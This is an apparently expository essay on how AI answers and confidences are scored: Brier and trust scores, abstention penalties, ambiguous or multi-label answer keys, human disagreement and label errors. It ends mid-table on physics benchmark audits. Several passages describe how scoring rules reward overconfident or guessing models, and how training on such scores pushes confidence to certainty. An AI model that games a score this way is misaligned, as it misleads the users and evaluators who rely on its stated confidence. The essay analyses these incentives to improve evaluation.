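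Any score that depends on the outcome, including the Brier score, will rate a 70% forecast of rain below a 95% forecast on a day when it rains. This does no harm if the 95% forecast scores enough worse on dry days to make up for it. A proper scoring rule also favours forecasters whose confidence is justified. Someone with better instruments, who can honestly say 95% on some evenings and 5% on others, will have a lower average Brier penalty than someone who can only say 70% every evening.

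Judging the forecaster requires a **second oracle** that knows the right probability given the evidence. This oracle would compare the forecast with 70% and score it as correct, whether or not it rained. It would give the colleague a lower score even on days when it rained.

The equation for the expected Brier penalty connects the two oracles. Its first term, (*c* − *p*)², is the penalty the second oracle could give a report for differing from the right probability. Its second term, *p*(1 − *p*), is the penalty due to incomplete evidence, which no report can reduce. If two forecasters predict the same events from the same evidence, the second term is the same for both, so over enough events their Brier scores will rank them as the second oracle would, even though only the first oracle scored them. Question-answer trust is not guaranteed to produce the same ranking as the second oracle.

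Judging a single forecast is much harder. If the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain on Tuesday, an evaluator can find out whether it rained but can't observe the probability itself. Checking the 70% against past frequencies to within five percentage points takes about 340 comparable days, and someone has to decide which days are comparable.

The alternative is to work out the right probability from the evidence, which Eric Neyman discusses in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024). Suppose 0.1% of people have a disease, and a test is ten times as likely to be positive for someone who has it as for someone who doesn't. Someone who tests positive then has about a 1% chance of having the disease. With five tests, the calculation also depends on whether they tend to go wrong together, and there may be no data on that. Even with complete data, exact calculation is intractable when there are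 many kinds of evidence. In weather forecasting, for example, Neyman notes that physics-based forecasts run on some of the world's fastest supercomputers and still do worse than historical averages beyond ten days.

There may also be no single right probability. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, give the example of evidence that supports only a range, such as a 50–70% chance of rain. Ordinary proper scoring rules can't handle a range, and earlier researchers had proved that several natural ways of scoring one can't reliably encourage honesty. Singh and colleagues address this by having the person who will use the forecast tell the forecaster, in part, how they will turn a range into a decision, for example by averaging it or by preparing for the worst case.

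In mathematics, the evidence can fully determine the answer. For example, the digits of a large number settle whether it is prime, so the right probability given the evidence is 0 or 1. A second oracle with unlimited computing power would therefore agree with the first and count any doubt as an error. To score a system fairly when it has only a few seconds to think, the second oracle has to allow for limits on reasoning as well as on evidence.

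### Why people trust witnesses

Wong and colleagues support their assumptions with three papers on how people judge others who turn out to be right or wrong. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on testimony. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes the second. A confident witness and an uncertain one gave 103 participants conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first, participants found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, participants found the uncertain one more credible.

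This supports the first assumption, because witnesses lost more credibility for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one. In *The benefits of knowing what you know*, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) give another explanation for the initial preference for the confident witness, which might otherwise seem to support the second assumption. In their account, people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy when they have nothing else to go on, and stop relying on it once they learn how well a person's confidence matches their record. In two further experiments with opposing witnesses, neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom participants believed. Credibility depended on how well calibrated the witnesses were and whether their beliefs had been justified.

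The second oracle judges by justification. People prefer a confident witness because they use confidence as a clue to the right answer. An oracle that already knows the answer doesn't have that reason to prefer confidence.

In a simplified version of the witness problem, two witnesses each make one right statement and one wrong one. The first is 95% confident both times and the second is 60% confident both times. Question-answer trust gives both witnesses 0.5, since (0.95 + 0.05)/2 = (0.6 + 0.4)/2 = 0.5. One minus the Brier penalty gives the first 0.55 and the second 0.74, so the less confident witness scores higher, as in the experiment. Raising β to 2 in the trust formula gives 0.48 and 0.38, so the overconfident witness scores higher.

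The third paper, *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019), offers more support for the second assumption because it alone reports that cautious people made a worse impression than confident ones. But the same research complicates the first assumption. According to Nathan Meikle, quoted in Mendoza College of Business' *Research: When overconfidence is an asset, and when it's a liability* (2018), people who showed their overconfidence nonverbally "remained the most trusted and desirable choice" even after participants learned they were overconfident. Apparently, people can keep others' trust after a mistake if they conveyed their confidence through their manner rather than through explicit claims. Confident wording can similarly sway the people who rate AI answers.

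So the three papers support the first assumption for explicit claims. On the second, they suggest that people often prefer confidence, but the 2007 and 2008 papers support calibration, rather than confidence, as the explanation of credibility. The evidence also may not apply to AI, because the participants in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* were college students judging human witnesses, and people may react differently to a number that a machine attaches to its answer.

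### When the system isn't trying to win

A defender of the 2020 scores could reply that best reports are irrelevant here. ResNet-50 had no information about how it would be scored. Its confidences were fixed before the test, and the scores only describe them.

This point is fair for the four networks, since none of them was gaming the test, but a score can rank fixed systems badly even when nobody games it. The honest system that is right 80% of the time still gets 0.68, while the system that is right 70% of the time and always certain gets 0.70.

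Bad rankings matter because people use them to choose models. Wong and colleagues recommend the NetTrustScore for quickly finding networks to consider deploying, and they hope the metrics will help regulators certify systems. The researchers who scored videos of breathing-tube insertion asked for scores above 0.8 before clinicians accept a model. A model that always reports full confidence passes that threshold if it is right more than 80% of the time, while a model that reports its actual accuracy as its confidence in every answer has to be right about 89% of the time.

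A developer can raise the score by sharpening the confidences after training, without changing any answers. Correcting overconfidence can lower the score. For example, if a network is right 80% of the time but reports a confidence of 0.9, correcting its confidence to 0.8 lowers its expected score from 0.74 to 0.68. Wong and colleagues suggest trying their scores with better-calibrated measures of confidence in future work, but in a case like this, better calibration would reduce the measured trust.

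Training on the score would be worse. The slope of the expected score is 2*p* − 1 at every confidence level, so training would keep raising the confidence in a probable answer until it reached 1. The developers of the four networks didn't train them this way, but evaluation scores still influence development. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that developers effectively optimize scores when they select data, architectures and algorithms.

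Language models weaken the reply further, because they can react to a scoring rule in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test. Without instructions about scoring, it declined to answer 63.2% of them, got 16.0% right and got 20.8% wrong. When the prompt explained that only correct answers would earn credit, it declined 1.5%, got 21.8% right and got 76.7% wrong.

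### Letting a system decline to answer

The 2020 scores have no category for "I don't know". The nearest equivalent is an answer with confidence 0, which earns full marks if it is wrong. A chatbot that answered every question wrongly, each time with confidence 0, would have a NetTrustScore of 1. An image classifier can't do this, because it has to report the confidence of its most likely class, but a chatbot that states its own confidence could. The Brier score has the same problem when it covers only the answer given, because a proper scoring rule rewards honest confidence without ensuring that the answer is useful.

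Most tests of language models have the opposite fault, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that declining to answer is never the best choice under this scoring, since at least one possible answer has some chance of earning the point. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but it could still score "I don't know" below a passable answer containing errors.

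Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold *t* and state it in the question. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). Answering is then worthwhile if

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0,

which simplifies to *p* > *t*. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, 0.75 means a penalty of 3, and 0.9 means a penalty of 9.

In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether this changes which systems look best. They added a simple safeguard to four leading models, in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. Under ordinary marking, the safeguard appeared harmful because it lowered GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA from 49% to 42%. When the questions stated a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30, and the other three models also improved. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four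 models had negative scores without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, uses a fixed penalty of 1, so a model's score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, gave 36 models 6,000 questions on 42 topics and told them that declining was better than being wrong. GPT-5 in its high-effort setting tied for the best accuracy at 39%, but it gave so many wrong answers that its score works out at about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, with 36% accuracy. Only three models scored above zero, so, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, a model that declined every question would have come fourth.

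A model that declined every question would no longer place so well. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports results on a revised version of the test from October 2026, and lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with a score of 54. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but comes third with a score of 46, so about 22% of its answers were wrong. The published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon imply that about 59% of its answers were right and 5% were wrong.

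Which of the two is more reliable depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. Without a penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 leads 68 to 59. With a penalty of 3, it would score about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45, although either model might answer differently if it knew about the harsher penalty. Kalai and colleagues object to a fixed penalty of 1 because it encourages a system to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, which may suit a pub quiz but not a question about how much weight a lift can carry. They acknowledge that stating the penalty also has a weakness, since users rarely include a threshold in their questions.

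An evaluator who doesn't know how harmful mistakes will be can average the score over all thresholds. The calculation is easiest with an equivalent version of the scoring, in which a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and declining earns *t*. Suppose a system answers whenever its confidence *c* is above *t*. Averaged over all values of *t* from 0 to 1, it earns *c* + (1 − *c*²)/2 on questions where its answer is right and (1 − *c*²)/2 where its answer is wrong. This score is the mean of accuracy and one minus the Brier penalty. It is still a proper scoring rule, because accuracy doesn't depend on the reported confidence. The chatbot that answers "banana" with confidence 0 now gets 0.5, the same as a system that declines every question.

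## What the oracle assumes about correct answers

Even with a proper scoring rule, an evaluator has to know which answers are right. Wong and colleagues write the oracle's answer as *z* = *O*(*x*), where *x* is the question, and count a system's answer *y* as right if *y* = *z*. This notation carries five premises:

1. Each question has a correct answer, because *O* returns something for every *x*.
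2. There is only one correct answer, because *O* returns a single *z*.
3. A judge can decide whether an answer matches it, because *y* = *z* always comes out true or false.
4. It stays correct over time, because *O*(*x*) contains no date.
5. It doesn't depend on the system under evaluation, because *O*(*x*) doesn't mention the system.

The square root of 169 satisfies all five. Many questions that people put to AI systems don't.

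### Premise 1: each question has a correct answer

One ImageNet photograph of an unbaked bagel is labelled "dough", and a network answered "bagel". In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) ask whether the network should be penalized for that answer. Dough turns into a bagel gradually, and English has no rule for when it becomes one. If the word "bagel" has no sharp boundary, even an oracle that knows every fact about the photograph has no correct answer *z* to return.

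Some philosophers, known as epistemicists, hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover. An oracle that knows everything would know these boundaries. This keeps the thought experiment coherent but doesn't help anyone who has to write an answer key. A more practical reply is to allow answers such as "borderline", "none of these" and "the picture doesn't show enough", so that a question without an ordinary answer still has a correct one.

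ImageNet would benefit from these extra answers. For *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024), an expert relabelled four classes of weasel-like animals in the validation images, the 50,000 photographs researchers normally use for testing. In the "black-footed ferret" class, 80% of the photographs showed domestic ferrets, which have no class of their own. In the "mink" class, the expert couldn't identify the animal in 30% of the photographs because the picture was poor or something hid its distinctive features.

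The questions about the dough and the obscured mink are both indeterminate, meaning that either no single answer is correct or the evidence can't settle which one is. But the obscured animal did belong to some species, so the oracle has an answer for it and marks down a classifier that says "mink" with a confidence of 0.5. The second oracle, which judged the rain forecast by the evidence, might give that classifier full marks.

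Evidence that looks insufficient is sometimes enough. A network correctly labeled a yellow car a taxi, although nothing about the car except its color suggested one. The five reviewers in Vasudevan's study confirmed the label by recognizing a bridge in the background, working out which city it was in, and finding photographs of taxis there with the same model and style of number plate.

This kind of investigation is slow, and dropping the difficult pictures is easier. For *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels for the 50,000 validation images and discarded the 3,163 that ended up with no label. That probably removed many of the pictures on which a system could have earned credit for being unsure.

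### Premise 2: there is only one correct answer

A photograph of a computer monitor usually also shows a screen, but ImageNet has a separate class for each and gives every photograph only one label. In the 2020 experiments, all four networks scored very low on trust for both classes. Hryniowski and colleagues found that ResNet-50's correct answers received less trust in the "monitor" class than in any other. The trust scores for its wrong answers in that class clustered near the middle of the scale and near zero.

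Later researchers doubt that the classes "monitor" and "screen" differ. Kisel and colleagues call the distinction questionable, along with the one between "laptop" and "notebook". Vasudevan and colleagues treat each pair as one class when they mark answers.

Overlapping classes are a plausible explanation for the low trust. Suppose a network is almost sure that a photograph shows some kind of display but can't tell which word the key uses. Softmax makes its confidences add up to 1, so it might give 0.48 to "monitor", 0.47 to "screen" and 0.05 to everything else. None of these studies tested the explanation. An evaluator could test it by rescoring the photographs with either label accepted, but the result depends on how the rescoring treats confidence:

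| Scoring of the answer "monitor" | Label is "monitor" | Label is "screen" |
|---|---|---|
| Only the label accepted | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Either accepted, confidence unchanged | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Either accepted, confidences added | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Accepting both labels without adding their confidences would lower the score, because question-answer trust scores a wrong answer with 0.48 confidence higher than a right answer with the same confidence. The score should instead use the network's confidence that the photograph shows a monitor or a screen, which is the sum of the two. If overlap between the labels explains the low trust on these two classes, the method in the last row should raise it to about the level of other classes.

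It would probably explain only part of the result. Splitting confidence between two labels produces scores near 0.5, which fits ResNet-50's low-confidence correct answers and the middle group of its wrong ones. A score near zero means that the network was confident in another label. Some of these answers may be plain mistakes, and others may come from photographs of a whole desk. According to Beyer and colleagues, 87% of ImageNet's "desktop computer" photographs also show a monitor. If a photograph shows both objects but is labeled "monitor", a network that answers "desktop computer" with confidence 0.95 scores 0.05.

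Photographs with several valid labels are common. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, asked people to label each object in 10,000 of the validation images and found objects from two or more classes in 2,156 of them. Kisel and colleagues put the share at 15–21%. Beyer and colleagues report 29%, but only for the images they relabelled. Their figure also includes photographs of one object that has two synonymous labels. In an extreme case, a photograph labelled "mouse" shows objects from at least 11 other classes, including a monitor, a screen, a laptop and a notebook.

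Tsipras and colleagues did this kind of rescoring for accuracy. When only ImageNet's label counted as correct, networks were roughly 10% less accurate on photographs with several objects than on the rest. The gap almost disappeared when the label of any object in the picture counted. Part of that recovery is expected, since a question with three right answers is easier than a question with one, but it shows how much scoring against a single label can understate what a network recognizes.

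A single label is hard to justify even if the question is about the main object, because for 650 of the 2,156 photographs, most people chose a different main object from the one in ImageNet's label. In a typical photograph of a soldier in a spiked helmet, people choose the military uniform, but the label names the helmet. The networks still predicted ImageNet's label for these photographs much more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random.

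Beyer and colleagues imagine a respondent who knows every valid label for a photograph and names one of them at random. Every answer is correct, but ImageNet's key accepts only one label per photograph, so this respondent would score only 29.9% on the "desktop computer" photographs. Two of the best networks of 2020 scored 71.1%, apparently because they had learned which valid label the key tends to list.

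The best reply is to let the oracle return a set of correct answers and check whether *y* belongs to it. This fixes the accuracy measure but not the trust scores, because softmax confidences must sum to 1 and the correct labels have to share that total. On the photograph of the mouse, a network that recognized all 12 kinds of object equally well could give each a confidence of only about 0.08, so its correct answer would be scored as extremely hesitant. Beyer and colleagues also trained networks that give each class a separate yes-or-no confidence, so several can be high at once. An evaluator could then score each label as a separate question.

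### When people disagree about the answer

A set of correct answers works only if people agree on what belongs in it. In one language test, people read that an elderly woman "crafts a design on a loom" and judged whether the statement "The woman is sewing" was correct. Of 100 people, 35 said it was definitely correct, 34 said definitely incorrect and 31 said neither. An answer key that keeps only the most popular answer would record "definitely correct", which led by one vote.

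Some researchers therefore keep the whole distribution of votes. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) did this in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They collected 511,400 judgements of 10,000 tiny photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes such as cat, dog and truck. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, has about 51 judgements per picture. They argue that a single label is the best training target only if every other label has a probability of zero, and human votes show that this is often false.

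They trained eight types of network on the distributions and, for comparison, on the single labels. Training on the distributions raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 photographs, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on less similar pictures, such as zebras that had to be classed as horses. It also made the networks much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right, which would help a user decide what to check.

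However, calibration scores can mislead when people disagree about the answers. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on every question, and a classifier reports exactly that split. If the majority answer counts as correct, the classifier is always right but its confidence is always 0.6, so it looks badly underconfident.

In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022), Baan, Aziz and colleagues demonstrated this with about 1,500 questions like the one about the loom, each with 100 human votes. A classifier that copied the human votes exactly had a calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model they trained for the task, had an error of only 0.14, although it chose the majority answer 74% of the time. The copying classifier always chose the majority answer, so its average confidence and its NetTrustScore must both have been 0.75. A classifier that picked the same answers and claimed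 certainty would have had no calibration error and a NetTrustScore of 1.

Baan and colleagues propose measuring how far the classifier's distribution is from the human one. They add up the absolute differences for each possible answer and halve the total. If a classifier is certain that the woman at the loom is sewing, its distance is (0.65 + 0.31 + 0.34)/2 = 0.65. A standard correction for overconfidence cut RoBERTa's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03 but reduced its average distance from the human votes only from 0.26 to 0.22. By this measure, most of the apparent improvement had little to do with matching people's uncertainty.

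The measure needs many votes per question. With two possible answers and only one vote, one minus the distance equals question-answer trust, so a classifier can again score higher by overstating its confidence.

Even 100 votes can hide what people think. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, consider raters who judge whether an AI system's output is, for example, helpful or toxic. Usually each rater has to choose one option, even if more than one seems reasonable. Two very different groups can then produce the same votes:

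| What 100 raters find reasonable | Votes if each must choose one | Raters who accept "toxic" if they may choose both |
|---|---|---|
| 50 only "toxic", 50 only "not toxic" | 50 to 50 | 50 |
| All 100 find both reasonable | 50 to 50 | 100 |

Raters in the first group disagree about the output, while those in the second agree that the question is open. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't in general reveal which group an evaluator has, even if no rater makes a mistake. The remedy is to add an option for each combination of answers, such as "maybe" for raters who find both reasonable.

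This can affect practical decisions. Guerdan and colleagues compared five AI models as judges of toxic comments. Their dataset contained only forced choices, so they had to assume what share of the raters who didn't choose "toxic" would have accepted it as reasonable. When they raised that share from 20% to 30%, a different model best matched human decisions.

Whether a distribution of opinion counts as truth depends on the question. If the question is whether most readers would find a comment insulting, the oracle's answer depends only on readers' opinions. But the capital of Australia is Canberra even if 60 out of 100 people say it is Sydney. A system that gives Sydney a probability of 0.6 matches how often those people give that answer, but it is wrong about which city is the capital.

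The CIFAR-10H photographs are mostly like the question about Australia. A blurred picture of a cat shows a cat, no matter how many people see a dog. The votes help show how much people can tell from the picture, but they aren't the same as the right probability given the evidence, because many people can make the same mistake.

People may agree about what the woman at the loom is doing and disagree about what "sewing" means. The votes then measure how many people read the word each way, which depends on who votes. Kisel and colleagues explain that British speakers use "weasel" for a few small species, while Americans may also apply it to minks and polecats. If an evaluator asked whether a mink is a weasel, the distribution of answers would depend on how many of the raters were American. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that no single population's distribution is universally correct.

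A defender of the oracle can reply that these questions are incomplete. "Would most British adults call this animal a weasel?" has one correct answer, and a survey could find it. Many indeterminate questions become determinate once someone chooses whose usage or standards count, but an oracle that only knows facts can't make that choice.

### Premise 3: a judge can decide whether an answer matches

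An answer can be right even if nobody can confirm it. This was a familiar problem in mathematics, where a proof can be too long for any one person to check. Proof checkers such as Lean are now the nearest thing to an oracle. A mathematician writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps.

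The human-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is about 15,000 pages long. Mathematicians announced in the early 1980s that it was complete, but it had a gap in one required case, the quasithin groups. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of well over 1,000 pages. Mathematicians had thus accepted a correct theorem with an incomplete proof. An evaluator who used that proof as a reference answer would have accepted a system's proof with the same gap, whereas a proof checker would have rejected it.

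A proof checker is less powerful than the oracle, which knows whether a statement is true before anyone has proved it. The checker can only assess the proof it receives. If it rejects that proof, the statement may still be true and another proof may succeed.

The checker also can't determine whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. If someone formalizes it but forgets the word "positive", zero is allowed, and 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample. An AI system could submit a one-line disproof, and the checker would rightly accept it, even though it refutes only the misstated version of the theorem.

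The best reply is that checking the statement is much easier than checking the proof. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a person who knows the formal language only has to read one line and a few definitions. The classification takes more work because its statement refers to several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, which must all be defined correctly. That is still far less work than reading 15,000 pages.

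Most questions outside mathematics have no such checker. When Vasudevan's reviewers disagreed about a photograph, they discussed it and then took a majority vote, recording a tie as "unclear". In a fair number of cases, the outcome changed because one reviewer had noticed evidence that the other four had missed, so a panel without that reviewer would have reached a different verdict.

Kisel and colleagues found that more than one study had reviewed about 57% of ImageNet's validation images, but the studies agreed on the labels for only 33% of the whole set. They attribute the disagreement partly to differences in method and in how each team understood the classes. An oracle would settle all of these cases by definition, but a team that takes its place has to adopt rules that another team may reject.

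### Premise 4: it stays correct over time

The correct answer to "Who is the prime minister?" changes after some elections. A system that names the previous prime minister with confidence 0.95 gets a question-answer trust of 0.05, although the same answer would have scored 0.95 before the change. Some penalty is fair, because a system with old information should be less sure of anything that could have changed. But the score doesn't distinguish this system from one that was never right.

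Word meanings also change. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database of English words that has separate entries for laptops and notebooks. According to Kisel and colleagues, people now use the two words interchangeably, so a label that was once the better description may no longer be.

Adding a date solves much of this. "Who was prime minister on 1 March 2020?" will always have the same answer, and an evaluator can likewise specify whose definition of "notebook" applies. This works well for test designers, who can date every question. Users rarely date their questions, and they usually want the current answer.

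An answer key may be revised because the correct answer has changed or because the old answer was always wrong. In 2006 astronomers adopted a new definition of "planet", which changed the number of planets in the solar system from nine to eight. But when astronomers discover another moon of Saturn, the old count was already wrong, and an oracle would have marked it wrong even before the discovery.

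An answer key can also become inconsistent while the facts and the language stay the same. ImageNet's creators collected the validation images up to three years after the training images and tried to follow the same procedure. The training images labelled "canoe" mainly show canoes, but the validation images with that label show only kayaks. Kisel and colleagues tested a model that matches pictures to written class names. When they replaced the name "canoe" with "kayak", the model's accuracy on that class rose from 48% to 100%.

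### Premise 5: it doesn't depend on the system under evaluation

Suppose a system has to answer yes or no to the question "Will your answer to this question be no?" Whichever answer it gives, the other one is correct. An oracle that can predict the system's reply knows which answer is correct, but that answer depends on the system as well as the question.

The same dependence can occur in ordinary forecasting. Suppose a widely trusted system publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If the forecast is 5%, customers stay calm and the risk is 5%, but if it is 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the risk becomes 99%. Both forecasts are honest, since each gives the true probability once it is public. The expected Brier penalty of an honest forecast is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0475 for the first and 0.0099 for the second. This proper scoring rule therefore gives a lower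 expected penalty to the forecast that makes the bank almost certain to fail.

The previous section's result, that honesty gives the best expected score, assumed that *p* stays the same whatever the system reports. An evaluator can ensure this by keeping the forecasts secret until the outcome is known. Tests on historical records meet the condition automatically, because the outcomes are already fixed. The Taiwanese credit-card holders, for example, had defaulted or paid before the network made its predictions. Once a lender acts on such predictions, however, an applicant who is refused a card can't default on it, and nobody finds out whether the prediction was right.

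Answer keys can depend on AI systems even when the ground truth doesn't. Beyer and colleagues used the predictions of image-recognition networks to suggest labels, which human raters then judged. If all the networks agreed with ImageNet's original label, the researchers kept it without human review. A label that no network suggested could therefore count as correct only if it was already ImageNet's label for that image.

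This puts a new network at a disadvantage when it notices something that earlier ones missed. Vasudevan and colleagues examined all 676 apparent mistakes that one large network made on about 20,000 photographs. An earlier team had used 70 networks to help find the valid labels for these photographs. In 221 cases, the large network gave an answer that none of the 70 had given. The reviewers decided that 140 of these answers were correct or that the existing label was wrong. For an answer given with confidence 0.9, the review would have raised the question-answer trust from 0.1 to 0.9.

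The objects were in the photographs before any network named them, so the oracle's answers haven't changed, and reviewing apparent mistakes brings the key closer to the oracle. But the review covered only photographs on which a network disagreed with the key. As Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge, if the key is wrong and every network makes the same mistake, the photograph never comes up for review.

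## Errors in answer keys and automatic tests

A question can meet all five premises and still have the wrong answer in the key, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia. In most published tests, fewer than one in ten questions have this kind of error. But the best AI systems now make so few real mistakes that even a low rate of key errors can account for most of the apparent mistakes an evaluator sees.

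### What key errors do to a trust score

Suppose a model is right 98% of the time, with confidence 0.99 when it is right and 0.60 when it is wrong. An oracle would give it a trust score of 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.978. An evaluator instead uses a key that is wrong on 5% of the questions, and the model finds those questions no harder or easier than the rest. If the model and the key never make the same mistake, the answers fall into four groups:

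| Model | Key | Share of answers | Trust by the oracle's marking | Trust by the key's marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 93.1% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| right | wrong | 4.9% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| wrong | right | 1.9% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| wrong | wrong | 0.1% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| **All answers** | | 100% | **0.978** | **0.930** |

Measured accuracy is 93.1%, so the evaluator counts 6.9% of the answers as wrong. But about 71% of these apparent errors (4.9 of the 6.9 percentage points) are correct answers to questions where the key is wrong.

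Marking errors most distort the measure of the model's confidence when it is wrong. Its real mistakes come with a confidence of 0.60, low enough that many users would check them. The evaluator averages them with correct answers that were marked wrong, which have a confidence of 0.99, and gets (4.9 × 0.99 + 2 × 0.60) / 6.9 = 0.88. The model then appears to make its mistakes confidently, which is the fault that Wong and colleagues designed their scores to expose.

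The distortion grows as models improve. A better model gives more right answers for a faulty key to reject, and it makes fewer real mistakes for them to hide among. With the same key and the same two confidences, the figures change as follows:

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Apparent errors that belong to the key | Apparent confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66.5% | 10% | 0.64 |
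| 90% | 85.5% | 31% | 0.72 |
| 98% | 93.1% | 71% | 0.88 |
| 99.5% | 94.5% | 91% | 0.95 |

Progress also becomes hard to see. If a developer cuts the model's true error rate from 2% to 1%, the measured rate falls only from 6.9% to 6.0%.

A proper scoring rule doesn't help here. Under the faulty key, the 98% model's Brier penalty rises from 0.007 to 0.055, and its logarithmic score falls from −0.03 to −0.25, because each right answer given with confidence 0.99 but marked wrong scores −4.6. A proper rule now rewards the model for reporting the true probability that its answer matches the key. An answer that is 99% likely to be right has only about a 94% chance of matching this key, so reporting 0.94 gives the best expected score.

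All of this assumes that the model and the key make different mistakes. A mistake they share is marked correct, which raises the model's score. A second model, with the same two confidences, is right on 970 of 1,000 questions. The key is wrong on 50 of the questions, and this model gives the key's wrong answer on 15 of them and the right answer on the other 35. It therefore matches the key on 950 questions, while the better model, which is right on 980, matches it on only 931. The trust scores are also in the wrong order, at 0.941 for the second model and 0.930 for the better one. A model's measured accuracy exceeds its true accuracy whenever, on the questions the key gets wrong, the model gives the key's answer more often than the right one.

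Models can come to share an answer key's errors in several ways. Their training data may come from the same people or process as the test, they may have been trained on the key itself, or another AI model with similar weaknesses may have helped write the key.

### Ten test sets in 2021

Researchers had studied wrong labels mainly in training data until Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched for them in ten popular test sets of images, text and audio, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Classifiers flagged the examples whose labels disagreed most with their predictions. Five paid workers then judged each flagged example, or each one in a random sample for the two largest sets. About half of the examples they checked were mislabeled. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels in a test set were wrong, ranging from 0.15% for a set of handwritten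 digits to 10% for a set of quick drawings.

These figures are minimums, because the workers saw only flagged examples. The method gave a figure of about 6% for ImageNet. Experts then looked at 1,000 unflagged ImageNet photographs and found problems with 16% of the labels, which puts the total nearer 20%. But more than half of those additional problems were photographs that showed both the labelled object and one from another class, so the label was incomplete rather than false.

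Correcting or removing the errors did not change how the models ranked on the benchmarks as a whole, but the rankings changed sharply on the mislabelled photographs alone. On those photographs, NASNet, a large network, ranked first out of 34 when scored against ImageNet's original labels and 29th when scored against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small network, went from last to first. The larger networks had apparently learned to reproduce systematic errors in the labels.

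Northcutt and colleagues then asked how common mislabelled photographs would have to be to change the overall ranking. They removed correctly labelled photographs at random, which raised the mislabelled share of the test from 2.9%. When that share reached about 9%, ResNet-18 scored higher than the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. An evaluator with only the original labels would still have chosen ResNet-50.

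This result is a warning about noisier datasets, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The study used ResNet-50's predictions to find suspect ImageNet photographs, and included a correction in the test only if the workers agreed with the label those predictions suggested. That procedure probably favours networks whose predictions resemble ResNet-50's. The study also did not establish whether large networks did badly because they had fitted errors in the training data.

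A few wrong labels can change a ranking more easily when the leading models' scores are close together and near the top of the scale. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) studied tests in which a system has to choose the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence, such as "bank" beside a river. Three professional lexicographers reviewed the labels that a panel of models had flagged as suspicious, and the team changed 211 labels and removed 56 questions. On the corrected test, the best model scored 95.6%, and the top three families of models were statistically indistinguishable.

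### Six physics benchmarks in 2026

The most detailed recent audit concerns physics. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, wanted to know why leading models scored poorly on physics benchmarks when physicists reported that the same models were very useful in their work. Faculty members and graduate researchers examined questions from six benchmarks and blamed each apparent failure on one of three causes:

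- **a benchmark error**, where the question is defective or its reference answer is wrong,
- **a grader error**, where the model's answer is right but the automatic marking rejects it,
- **a model error**, where the question and the reference answer are sound and the model is wrong.

The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of 2,500 expert-level questions. Scores are averages over four attempts at each question, except for the original CritPt score, which is an average over five.

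| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Score before | Score after | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 26 | 48 | 0 |
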